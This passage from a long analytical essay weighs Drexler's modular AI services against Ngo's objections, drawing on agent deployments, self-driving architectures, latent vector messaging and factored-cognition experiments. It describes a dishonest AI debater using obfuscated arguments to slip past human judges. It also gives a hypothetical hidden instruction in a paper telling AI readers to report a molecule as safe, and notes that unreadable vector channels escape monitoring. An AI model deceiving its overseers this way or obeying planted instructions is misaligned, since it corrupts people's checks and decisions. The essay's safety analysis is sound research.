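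Copying the core therefore answers Ngo's objection as far as training costs go. Developers already do something similar when they fine-tune a finished general model, training it a little further on examples of one task. Drexler notes that fine-tuning avoids some of the costs of specialisation. But every specialist then contains the core. This is harmless if the core is little more than grammar and arithmetic, but if it includes reasoning, planning and following instructions, each specialist is a general model with some extra knowledge and is not narrow in capability.

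Nobody knows how large the core has to be, but there is some evidence that narrow skills can depend on broader training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros. Each of four simple tasks was to tell whether a particular group of four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. A compound task was to do the same for all sixteen digits together. The compound task was learned by 27 of 40 networks that also trained on the simple tasks, but by none of 40 that trained on it alone, even after two billion examples.

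The networks seem to have needed the simple skills as stepping stones. But the puzzle is contrived, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, and the "broad" training consisted of the task's own parts. They also point out that self-driving cars do well without training on a broad collection of text. The experiment supports the idea of a core, but it doesn't show that a good toxicity model has to know Roman history.

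Ngo made a second point about efficiency, which copying the core does not address. A system that picks up new tasks as quickly as people do doesn't need retraining for each one. General language models now do this for many tasks, because a user can describe the task in the model's context. Drexler's service-building service can still be the better choice when a task recurs often enough to justify the cost of a dedicated model, but for a task that comes up once, giving a general model a paragraph of instructions is much cheaper.

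### How large the units would be

The economist Robin Hanson saw this as a dispute about size. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he observed that Drexler and his critics agree that it is easier to see and control what passes between services than what happens inside them. They disagree about whether some tasks will be so much more efficient to do together that nobody would split them up, producing large services, or "lumps", with a scope wide enough to be dangerous.

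Hanson compared this with an old prediction about firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giants. Most scholars now doubt this would happen even without regulation. Economists study the question as a choice between making and buying. A firm tends to do better by making things that it must coordinate closely with its main decisions, or that it would struggle to specify in a contract. Otherwise, Hanson wrote, smaller units tend to be more efficient. Hanson also thought the critics were repeating a beginner's mistake about software by underestimating how hard it is to build a large system without much internal structure.

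The choice between making and buying suggests that the drug programme would have modules of very different sizes. A company can easily contract out a toxicity test because it can say in advance what the test should measure, but the decision to abandon a protein is harder to contract out because it depends on everything else the company has learned. Small modules would run the tests, while one large module would make many of the important decisions. So even if Hanson is right that most units will be small, the largest may still be large enough to worry about.

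Products and professions also provide mixed evidence. Aircraft manufacturers buy many complex parts from suppliers, which is practical when the buyer can specify and test the part. But a cardiologist trains as a doctor first and specialises later. Medical specialists therefore share a large body of knowledge, and the boundaries between specialties partly reflect how much one person can learn in a career. Cottier and Shah noted that machines need not have that limit.

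A deeper problem with using human organisations as evidence is that they divide work among people, each of whom is a general agent. A toxicologist hired to run tests can also notice that a request makes no sense, ask the chemists what they really need, or warn a director that the whole programme is in trouble. Organisations constantly depend on this kind of behaviour, though job descriptions leave most of it out. Their success shows that workers with limited knowledge and assignments can do very complex things together, but not that workers with limited *abilities* could do the same.

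Ngo drew a stronger conclusion from human generality. Humans are the only example of general intelligence so far, and they are individuals who pursue open-ended goals, so Ngo expected general AI to be similar. One example is weak evidence for that, since the pressures that led evolution to produce such individuals may not apply to AI development. The weaker point about organisations doesn't depend on Ngo's prediction. Drexler wants to infer from organisations, his main example, that bounded components are enough, but the people who make them up are not bounded in the relevant way.

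### What developers deploy

The best evidence on current practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with AI agents in production or pilot use and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Seventeen used closed models, mostly the leading general ones. Five fine-tuned models for at least some of their work, and four of those combined them with off-the-shelf models.

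The work was usually narrow. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that helps doctors get insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but cannot change the steps. Teams set such limits by giving the model instructions and only a few tools.

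Specialised models have a place in these systems. Of 22 surveyed systems, 59% used more than one model, and three of the interviewed teams paired a model built for chemistry with a general one. But some teams used several models because a new version had broken something and they had to keep the old one running. Concern about such changes also discouraged fine-tuning, since a team may have to repeat the work whenever the underlying model changes. Many teams also thought the cost of running a top model was trivial compared with the salaries of the experts it assisted. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own contacts and the data are a year old, but they suggest that most modules are general models with narrow instructions.

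Drexler says there are few specialised models partly because cardiologists, for example, rarely know how to train models, and AI companies rarely know cardiology. That made it easier to spend money on one model that learns everything. He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle by guiding experts through the work. As an example of a system that already coordinates specialists, he cites Biomni, from a group at Stanford. In Biomni, a general language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, and some of the packages contain trained models of their own. Biomni has narrow components of the kind Drexler described in 2019, but a general model decides when to use them.

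*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at Nvidia, predicts that small models will take over most of the work of AI agents. It defines a small model as one that runs well on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion parameters. Most calls that an agent makes to a model are for repetitive, limited tasks, such as extracting a date or filling in a form for another program. Developers write long instructions to restrict a large general model to these tasks, and the paper argues that a small model fine-tuned for them would do as well. It estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

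The paper also proposes a way to switch from a large model to small ones. A company records the calls its agent makes to the large model, sorts them into recurring types, and fine-tunes a small model for each type, which takes perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples. It then repeats the process as new data come in. This is in effect a simple version of Drexler's service-building service, in which the way the general model is used shows which services are worth building.

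The obvious objection is that a large model understands language and the world better than a small one of the same generation, which helps even with narrow tasks. The paper replies that fine-tuning and extra computation at the time of use can close the gap. It also argues that general understanding is of little use for the subtasks, because agents break complex problems into very simple pieces. This second argument holds only if the problems can be broken down this way, which Ngo doubts.

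A later test supports part of the prediction. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared 16 freely downloadable models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters with GPT-5, a large general model that newer ones have since overtaken. The 30 tasks covered six levels of difficulty. The best of the smaller models overall, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, solved 60.0% of the tasks, against 59.6% for GPT-5. Each solved task cost about a fifteenth as much as with GPT-5 when Gemma ran on a desktop computer, or a third as much when it ran on rented hardware.

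| Type of task | Gemma 4 (26 billion) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| Using one tool | 100% | 97.8% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Choosing a path after an intermediate result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining several sources that may conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Planning over up to ten steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10.2% |

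The overall tie makes the smaller model look slightly better against GPT-5 than it was. All nine of GPT-5's failures at the first level came from one summarising task, in which it used technical terms that the automatic scorer did not recognise. Counting those answers as correct would raise GPT-5's total by about three percentage points. On the three middle levels, the samples were too small to show that the models were equally good.

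The clearest difference is in planning, where GPT-5 was better but still failed nine times out of ten. Model size does not fully explain the difference, since another model with only 8 billion parameters solved 16% of the planning tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee also tried a prompt that told models to work through a task in structured parts, and every model they tested did worse with it. A small model may handle a simple subtask well but still be unable to divide a task into subtasks.

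Most of the small models in this test were general models that had not been fine-tuned for the tasks, so the test is better evidence about size than about specialisation. *AgenticQwen* (2026) comes closer to the position paper's proposal, because its developers trained small models specifically to reason and use tools. These models specialise in using tools across many subjects, rather than in one subject. They perform strongly for their size, and one production system uses them for data analysis. They still have trouble with very open-ended work and with tasks that require a long context, such as extended searches for information.

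### Narrow in role, narrow in capability

In 2019, Drexler expected cost pressure to make modules narrow in capability, so that an efficient translation system would never be able to plan a vehicle's route. Today a single language model can translate a letter and plan a journey. Developers found that they could spread the cost of one large model over millions of different uses, since some customers will pay for abilities that others don't need. Karmakar and Chatterjee's prices suggest that this cost pressure still exists for simple, frequent tasks, but that it favours smaller models, which may also be general.

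Suppose the drug company has two toxicity modules. One is a network that takes the structure of a molecule and returns a number, and the other is a general language model instructed to read the relevant papers and write an assessment. Both have an hour and a fixed budget. If one of the papers contains a hidden instruction for any AI reader to report the molecule as safe, the language model might obey it, but the network can't read it because its only input is the molecule's structure.

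Other safeguards weaken in the same way. Controlling what information a module receives does less to limit a general model, which has already learned a great deal in training. Even if the company leaves the regulator out of the second module's context, that module will still have learned what regulators look for. A general model's output is also harder to check, because it can argue persuasively for a wrong answer, while the first module can return only a number.

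Drexler also suggested monitoring which services a system calls. A system that organises food production has ordinary reasons to call cooking and delivery services, but a call to a service that synthesises nerve poisons should raise an alarm. This works only if the dangerous ability is in a separate service. When one general model fills every role, every call goes to the same model, so a monitor has to understand the content of the request. Using one model also makes checking less independent, because a reviewer and a designer that are copies of it may well miss the same errors.

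Some limits on a role hold regardless of what the model can do. Pan and colleagues describe agents that can read a company's systems but not change them, agents that work in an isolated copy until their changes pass fixed tests, and agents with only the access rights of the person using them. A general model without permission to order chemicals can't order them, however it interprets its instructions. These controls restrict what a module does directly, but they have much less effect on what it can achieve through a report that people or other modules act on. Dai raised this problem about plans.

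A network that can only design molecules can still design a poison if somebody asks it to, but it can't take up another task, pursue a plan of its own or talk its users into something. People proposed bounded services to avoid those last three dangers, and giving a more broadly capable system a narrow role only makes them less likely.

Training a general model and then removing what a module doesn't need might combine the advantages of general and narrow models. Michaud and colleagues tried this by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep. In their artificial puzzles, that skill was often entangled with the one they wanted to remove, and a little retraining could partly restore the unwanted skill. An extra training step that pushed the network to use fewer neurons solved this in the puzzles.

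Michaud and colleagues also cut down a language model with a billion parameters to specialise it in predicting Python code. Deleting neurons and then retraining took less compute than training a small Python model from scratch. But after enough retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them by relevance, which suggests that the model had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They did not test whether the smaller model had lost its other abilities, so their results don't show that it could only predict Python.

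Even if such methods improve, they will be easiest to use where the safety problem is smallest. Developers can already use a small model to extract a date, but that task raises little safety concern. Small models fall furthest behind in planning, and both the position paper and Drexler's essay allow for large general models to do that work. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler calls generality itself a specialised role and assigns it to the models that direct all the others.

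## What is lost at the boundaries between modules

A general model that directs specialists depends on what they report back. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo doubted that modules could pass on everything that matters. Ngo's example was the essay itself, written while Ngo's overall impression of Drexler's ideas kept changing. Ngo couldn't see how several services could share the work of understanding an idea, or how one service that understood it would work with another that wrote essays.

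Suppose one module summarises Drexler's report in ten pages, and a second writes a critique from the summary. Part of the critique concerns human oversight, and its argument depends on whether Drexler considers oversight essential or merely convenient. The summary omits this because nothing suggested that it would matter. The second module could query the first, but only if something in the summary reveals the gap. Otherwise it will produce a fluent paragraph attacking a position Drexler doesn't hold. Someone who had read the whole report might notice the problem while writing, and revise both the paragraph and their view of the report.

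Ngo objects only to modules and interfaces that humans must specify or understand. Ngo expects learned ones to do much better, because people aren't clever enough to work out the best internal structures. Self-driving cars are a good test, because engineers have built them with both designed and learned interfaces.

### A pedestrian behind a van

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving car's software as a chain of modules. A perception module takes data from the cameras and other sensors and returns a list of objects, with the category, position and speed of each. A prediction module forecasts how those objects will move over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking.

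In a hypothetical case, this car is approaching a parked van on a residential street. A woman is standing behind the van, looking at her phone and leaning towards the road, with only her head and one shoulder in view. The perception module gives the shape a 30% chance of being a pedestrian. Its designers set it to list only objects with a probability of at least 50%, because otherwise the car would keep braking for people who aren't there. The list therefore includes the van but not the woman. The prediction module makes no forecast for her, and the planning module keeps the car at its current speed.

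A better planner wouldn't help. The perception module turns the sensor data *x* into a list *f*(*x*), and the planner turns that list into a path *g*(*f*(*x*)). The list for this street is the same as it would be if nobody were behind the van. Whenever *f* gives two scenes the same list, the car does the same thing in both, whatever *g* is.

Another problem is that the perception module applies a fixed threshold, when the planner should choose one based on speed and traffic. Suppose that hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for no reason, and that slowing down would prevent the collision. Then the car should slow down whenever the chance that someone is about to step out exceeds 1 in 1,000. On a motorway, where sudden braking can cause a crash, the chance would have to be higher.

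The designers could also pass on the probability, but "pedestrian, 30%" still leaves out the phone and the lean, which affect whether she will step out. If they add fields for gaze and posture, the next scene may involve something those fields don't cover, such as a football rolling out from under the van. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically returns only a box and a category for each object, without the surrounding context. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, doubts that anyone can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

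Later stages of a pipeline also have no automatic way to correct earlier ones. Developers usually train a detector on labelled images and score it on how well it finds objects. Missing the woman lowers its score no more than missing a pedestrian on the far pavement who is walking away. After a near miss, an engineer can trace the error and adjust the detector, but the detector's training doesn't use the planner's failures.

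In an end-to-end system, one network takes in the sensor data and returns a path or driving commands, and developers train it to match good driving. For each training example, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the final error, and training adjusts the parameters accordingly, including those that process the raw images. If good drivers slow down when a shoulder shows behind a van, the network can learn to do the same even though nobody labelled the shoulders. The pipeline's threshold blocks backpropagation. Raising the woman's probability from 30% to 31% leaves the list unchanged, so the path doesn't change either, and backpropagation produces no adjustment.

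As the end-to-end car approaches the van, faint evidence of the woman's presence and posture passes through the network as numbers and can slow the car a little. There is no intermediate list of detected objects that could omit her. But if the car doesn't slow down, its engineers can't simply look up whether the network failed to detect her or detected her and chose the wrong path.

### Tesla's case and independent tests

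In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI software, Elluswamy (2025), explained why the company had replaced its modules with a single large network. The modules were easier to debug, but the interface between perception and planning was ill-defined and could lose critical information. Carrying uncertainty through the whole system was also very hard. Elluswamy showed cars moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, waiting for chickens to cross the road, and reversing to get around stationary geese.

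These examples are weaker evidence about interfaces than they seem, because Tesla replaced hand-written rules with learned behaviour at the same time as it replaced a designed interface with a learned one. The first change may account for much of the improvement. The difficulty with the puddle was writing code that weighs it against the risk of entering the oncoming lane. A planner that learned from examples could do this using a list that included the puddle and any oncoming cars. If the list had a category for birds, it could also distinguish walking chickens from stationary geese by their speed.

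Elluswamy's talk included another scene much like the one with the van. A Tesla had driven a little too close to a pedestrian who emerged from behind a car. When Tesla replayed the scene in a simulator with a newer network, the car began to move aside much earlier, as soon as the pedestrian appeared. The newer network was clearly better, but the older one was probably end-to-end too, so the replay doesn't compare end-to-end and modular designs.

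Independent researchers have isolated the effect of the interface more carefully. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared two ways of describing a scene to a planner, both using the same number of tokens (here, small blocks of numbers). One generated a coarse overhead map directly, while the other generated a detailed map and compressed it with a component called a tokenizer. The car drove significantly worse with the coarse map. Since the number of tokens was the same, the difference came from which details they preserved.

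*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) suggests that some failures come from a module itself rather than from information lost at the interface. It tested two planners that take lists of objects as input, using 16-second simulated drives. A drive succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no rules and didn't stall. With perfect lists of the objects in the cameras' view, one planner succeeded in 89.7% of cases and the other in 56.8%. So in at least three quarters of the cases where the second planner failed, the first succeeded with the same kind of list, which means the interface carried enough information and the failure came from the planner.

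Engineers need a readable interface to replace one module's output with the right answer and see what changes. A network that goes straight from images to steering has no object list to replace.

End-to-end training also doesn't guarantee that information passes freely between stages. *MOJITO* (2026) points out that most existing end-to-end systems still have a perception stage that compresses the scene for a separate planner. Training can shape what the perception stage keeps, but while the car is driving, the planner can't go back to the sensor data to check what is behind the van.

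Designed intermediate tasks may still be useful inside such a system. *MAP*, a 2025 paper on map-assisted planning, reports that disabling the outputs of some intermediate modules in an existing end-to-end system reduced performance only marginally. However, the paper's own system, which left out the modules for tracking objects and predicting their motion, did relatively poorly on collisions, and the paper suggests this was mainly because those modules were missing. Average accuracy depends mostly on ordinary driving, so it can hide a weakness in rare scenes like the one with the van.

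### Training together, checking separately

Developers can train separate modules jointly instead of replacing them with a single undivided network. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier systems whose modules could be trained jointly, which removed information bottlenecks between them. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, says that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many parts it has.

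Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system of this kind with three large components. The first is built for quick reactions and combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and choose a path. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, and training signals pass back through the whole system. The system also produces readable descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks each path that the driving model proposes.

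In this system, the embeddings could let the woman behind the van influence the path even if she is missing from the readable list. The separate check may not help her, because to the extent that it relies on the list, it can reject a path that hits the van but not one that hits an unlisted pedestrian. If she is on the list, engineers can tell that the system detected her, but not whether the path took her into account.

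According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry's early systems used separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. This approach became unmaintainable as the systems grew. Waymo merged its modules into fewer, larger models but stopped short of a single network, because it is hard to understand how such a network makes decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale at which it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has years of testing behind it.

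Wayve, another self-driving company, trains one model for the whole driving task and argues that this makes the model easier to adapt to new cities. But Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram and suspects the companies differ less than they claim. Tesla's network can also identify objects and traffic lights, or explain a decision in words. Elluswamy calls these outputs auxiliary because only the driving commands matter in the car, but engineers use them for debugging.

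Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, which is strong evidence that a hybrid can work. But the companies' safety records don't show whether a hybrid is better than a single network, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps and training data.

Evidence from self-driving cars supports Ngo's claim about interfaces that humans specify in full. Waymo and Tesla moved away from them, and Wayve chose to train a single model instead. The claim about interfaces that humans can merely *understand* holds up less well, since Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, gives each large component a known function and keeps a human-readable description of the scene alongside the learned one.

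### A larger module is still a module

In 2019, Drexler accepted that end-to-end training is powerful and tends to produce black boxes, but he argued that each black box still has a limited scope. For example, a network that steers a car from camera images can be a bounded module whose task ends when the passenger arrives. A general system would have many tasks, each with its own final result, and he saw no compelling advantage in training a single network both to drive and to hold a witty conversation.

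He also argued that training on a single task can miss what another task would teach. Children chase balls into roads too rarely for a driving system to learn much from it, but they often chase balls in playgrounds. A separate module with a broad model of human behaviour could supply what the driving data lack. Drexler added that components can be distinct yet deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations. Waymo's Gemini-trained component fits this description fairly well, although its broader knowledge comes from a general model rather than a specialist one.

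The same reply works for Ngo's essay. A language model can now read Drexler's report and write a critique of it in a single context, so nothing has to pass from an understanding module to a writing module. The task is still bounded, since it ends when the critique is finished. Ngo's example therefore shows that some modules must be large enough to cover several activities, but not that they must be open-ended agents.

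This reply is less reassuring for a drug programme, where a module that covered all the interdependent steps would contain most of the work. End-to-end training is also much harder in drug development. A driving network can learn from a huge number of recorded journeys, whereas a company completes few drug programmes, and each takes years. The company can't learn the best interface between chemistry and toxicology from so few final results, so it has to design one or rely on general models that learned to communicate from other data. The success of learned interfaces in driving therefore doesn't show that a unified agent would have the same advantage in drug development.

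A narrow interface can improve safety. Drexler argues that developers can leave a module opaque inside if they control what enters and leaves it. A module can't pass on information that it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. If a toxicity module has only ever received molecular structures and test results, it can't slant its answers to suit the company's finances. The same principle made the planner useless in the scene with the van, because no later processing could recover what the object list had left out.

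Drexler also suggests giving a module access to an outside tool during training, so that it is less likely to develop the same ability internally and people can observe when it uses the tool. Both controls limit general language models less, and even narrow modules involve a tradeoff between safety and performance. Each extra detail the company passes to the toxicity module might improve its estimate, but also gives it more information to misuse.

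### Modules that exchange vectors

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler predicts that AI models will pass vectors, which are lists of numbers, to one another instead of text. Inside a language model, vectors represent each token and its context, and the model turns them into words only at the end. Passing them on directly would give language models a learned interface like the embeddings in Waymo's cars.

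*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods for passing vectors between models instead of text. A token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, because it is one choice from a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 130,000. A vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers can hold about 131,000 bits. It can also reflect the other words the model could have chosen and their probabilities, which text normally leaves out, just as a list of detected objects can leave out a 30% chance of a pedestrian. But a text of about 8,000 tokens can hold as much as that vector, and much of the vector's capacity may hold nothing useful to the receiver.

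Some methods pass one model's cache, the intermediate results it stores for every token it has read, to another model. A receiver that can use this cache can continue almost as if it had read the same material. That would help Ngo's writing module, which has only a summary of Drexler's report. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested cases in which the receiver hadn't seen the sender's material. Among Qwen3 models, its method beat both text and an earlier cache-sharing method in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. In early experiments for *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) sent a compressed summary of what the receiver lacked. This raised the rate of exactly correct answers by 23% and was 8.5 times as fast as text.

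A message may improve the receiver's results even if the receiver doesn't use the information in it. Zhang and Emu (2026) checked for this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by replacing the message with one the sender had produced for a different problem. Any gain that remained couldn't have come from information about the problem being solved. They tested two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on school arithmetic and competition mathematics. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with sending no message.

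| Problems and model size | Change with the right message | Change with a message about another problem | Difference due to the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition, 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| Arithmetic, 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Arithmetic, 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

More than half of the gain on competition problems remained when the message was about the wrong problem. For the smaller model on arithmetic, the benefit of the message's content and the harm from receiving any message nearly cancelled out. Zhang and Emu used only 40 to 100 problems in each test, and the content effects for the larger model could be due to chance. Still, their results show that a gain in accuracy can greatly overstate how much information one module has passed to another.

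Drexler's prediction is also in tension with the safety case in the same essay, where he expects systems of specialists to have explicit interfaces and comprehensible components, which people can monitor and constrain. Shah, summarizing Drexler, also says that clearly defined channels make a system transparent even when its modules are opaque. People can read text passed between modules, but not vectors. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that replacing text with vectors can also make a system much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

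The two positions are compatible if an explicit interface only means that people know which modules are connected and what information each one receives. The drug company could still keep its financial records away from the toxicity module even if the modules used a format that people can't read. But it could no longer notice if the chemistry module's message included a request for a favourable result.

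As a partial remedy, Drexler proposed in 2019 that another network be trained to extract a particular kind of information from a module's vectors. If that network can't find any image information, for example, the vectors probably don't contain any. He limited this to representations that aren't adversarially opaque, meaning ones that don't actively conceal their content. The method also requires someone to decide in advance what to look for, so a monitor trained to detect requests for favourable results could miss a dangerous message its designers hadn't anticipated.

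## Experiments in which no worker sees the whole task

When Ngo doubted in 2019 that several services could share the work of understanding an idea, researchers had already begun to test something similar on people. Their hypothesis, factored cognition, is that people can do complex thinking by breaking it into small tasks, each solvable without knowing the larger task. If the larger task is a hard physics problem, someone working on one piece should not need to know that it involves physics. Members of ordinary teams, by contrast, usually know what the project is.

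### A tree of questions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed organising such work as a tree. A worker receives a question and a short time, say ten minutes, to deal with it. The worker can answer directly, or write simpler questions for other workers and combine their answers. Those workers can do the same, until the questions are simple enough to answer directly.

Suppose the drug company wants to know whether a molecule is safe enough to try in people. It has 40 five-page reports on animal tests, and a rule that the lowest harmful dose must be at least ten times the dose patients will need. The tree has 43 workers:

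| Workers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the molecule safe enough to try in people? | No, because 8 is only four times 2 |
| 1 | What dose will patients need? | 2 mg per kg |
| 1 | What is the lowest dose that harmed animals in any test? | 8 mg per kg |
| 40 | What is the lowest harmful dose in this report? | 30, 8, 45 and so on |

No worker reads more than five pages, yet the answer takes account of all 200. But suppose that in 30 of the reports, a few animals ate slightly less than usual at a dose of only 1 mg. No worker would call that harm, so none would report it. Someone who read all the reports would probably notice the pattern. The workers can find it only if one higher up the tree thinks to ask about it.

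Christiano's iterated amplification, which Shah compared with Drexler's model, uses trees like this to train more capable models. A person with ten copies of a simple assistant makes a group of 11 workers. Developers train a model to give the answers the group would give, then put ten copies of that model under a person. This second group imitates a tree of 111 workers, and a third round would imitate 1,111.

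If AI services develop in a similar order, how deep a tree a service needs affects how early it can arrive. In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler, Dai worried that crucial safety services might appear only high in the tree, or outside it, and that it would be hard to restrict access to the simpler services below. Shah agreed that the concern was reasonable.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

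In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment that ran from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. Ben Goldhaber led it with help from Ought, a nonprofit research organisation. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle that required writing a program, then left notes and code for someone who had never seen the puzzle. One commenter explained that such short turns are of interest because developers can collect many samples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

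The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. The comparison is rough because only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players in turn, and some of the others may have run out of volunteers.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle and still left a mistake in a single line of code. One participant recalled that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes, which took the whole turn to read. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to separate out because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

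Goldhaber did not think the experiment settled much, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results. It was also an imperfect test of a question tree. Players had the whole puzzle and all the notes in front of them, but not enough time to read them. They were more like an agent that starts afresh every morning with the full record of a drug programme.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

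Ought (2020) then tested whether people could at least check an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case.

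The judges had not read the review. Some decided whether the quotations supported a single subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, with about four steps each. With the settings that worked best, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and another plausible choice gave 59%. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so the arguments helped.

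Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. No short quotation showed their age, though the rest of the review made it clear, partly by mentioning that one was a college graduate. In other cases a true claim failed because the evidence for it was spread over a whole paragraph, since a reviewer can make it obvious that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

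Ought thought it would help to use larger trees and to let the opposing expert explain an objection instead of only quoting. Some of the information loss therefore came from this particular interface. But the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and many steps were still too complicated for them.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried the same idea with a trained model. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used versions of GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Its input also included as many summaries of earlier parts as would fit in its context.

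People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They didn't need to read the book because they only had to compare a summary with its short input. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much if it had come from people who had read the whole book.

For the test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, ratings that human-written summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human-written ones. They also scored lower than the model's work on any individual step.

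Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. The best human summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* follows him from school in Hawaii to the White House, while the model's best starts with his election victory and leaves out his childhood, his marriage and the campaign. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which was given only that passage, mistook this for a marriage proposal.

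Supplying more of the chapter would correct that mistake. Wu and colleagues were less sure how to handle a love or resentment that builds up through details that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The animals that ate slightly less than usual present the same problem.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Ought's judges had to look at every step, which is impractical for an argument with a million steps. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate to avoid this. One AI system splits its argument into subclaims, and an opponent picks the one it considers false. The first system then splits that subclaim, and they continue until a person can judge the remaining subclaim. If every claim splits into ten, six rounds can reach any one of a million small claims, but the opponent has to know which branch contains the mistake.

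Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is wrong although neither can find the faulty step. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The debater divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

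Exactly one of those ten claims is false. The opponent would have to factor the number to identify it, which can take more computing than anyone has. The opponent can therefore only guess, and after six rounds has a one in a million chance of having reached the false claim.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying with human debaters. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim implies the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater relies on many false assumptions without having to know which ones are false.

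A judge can't easily tell these arguments from honest ones, which may also be long and depend on every step. Checking a few steps doesn't help, because nearly all of them are correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that they would fail only if many steps were wrong. They believed many important decisions can't be justified in either way. For example, an experienced chemist may rightly distrust a molecule because similar ones have failed, yet be unable to turn that judgement into a short series of steps a layperson could check.

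This is also a problem for iterated amplification, which relies on similar trees, and for a company that has a separate module check each step of a plan. Every check could pass even though the plan is bad.

### Prover-estimator debate

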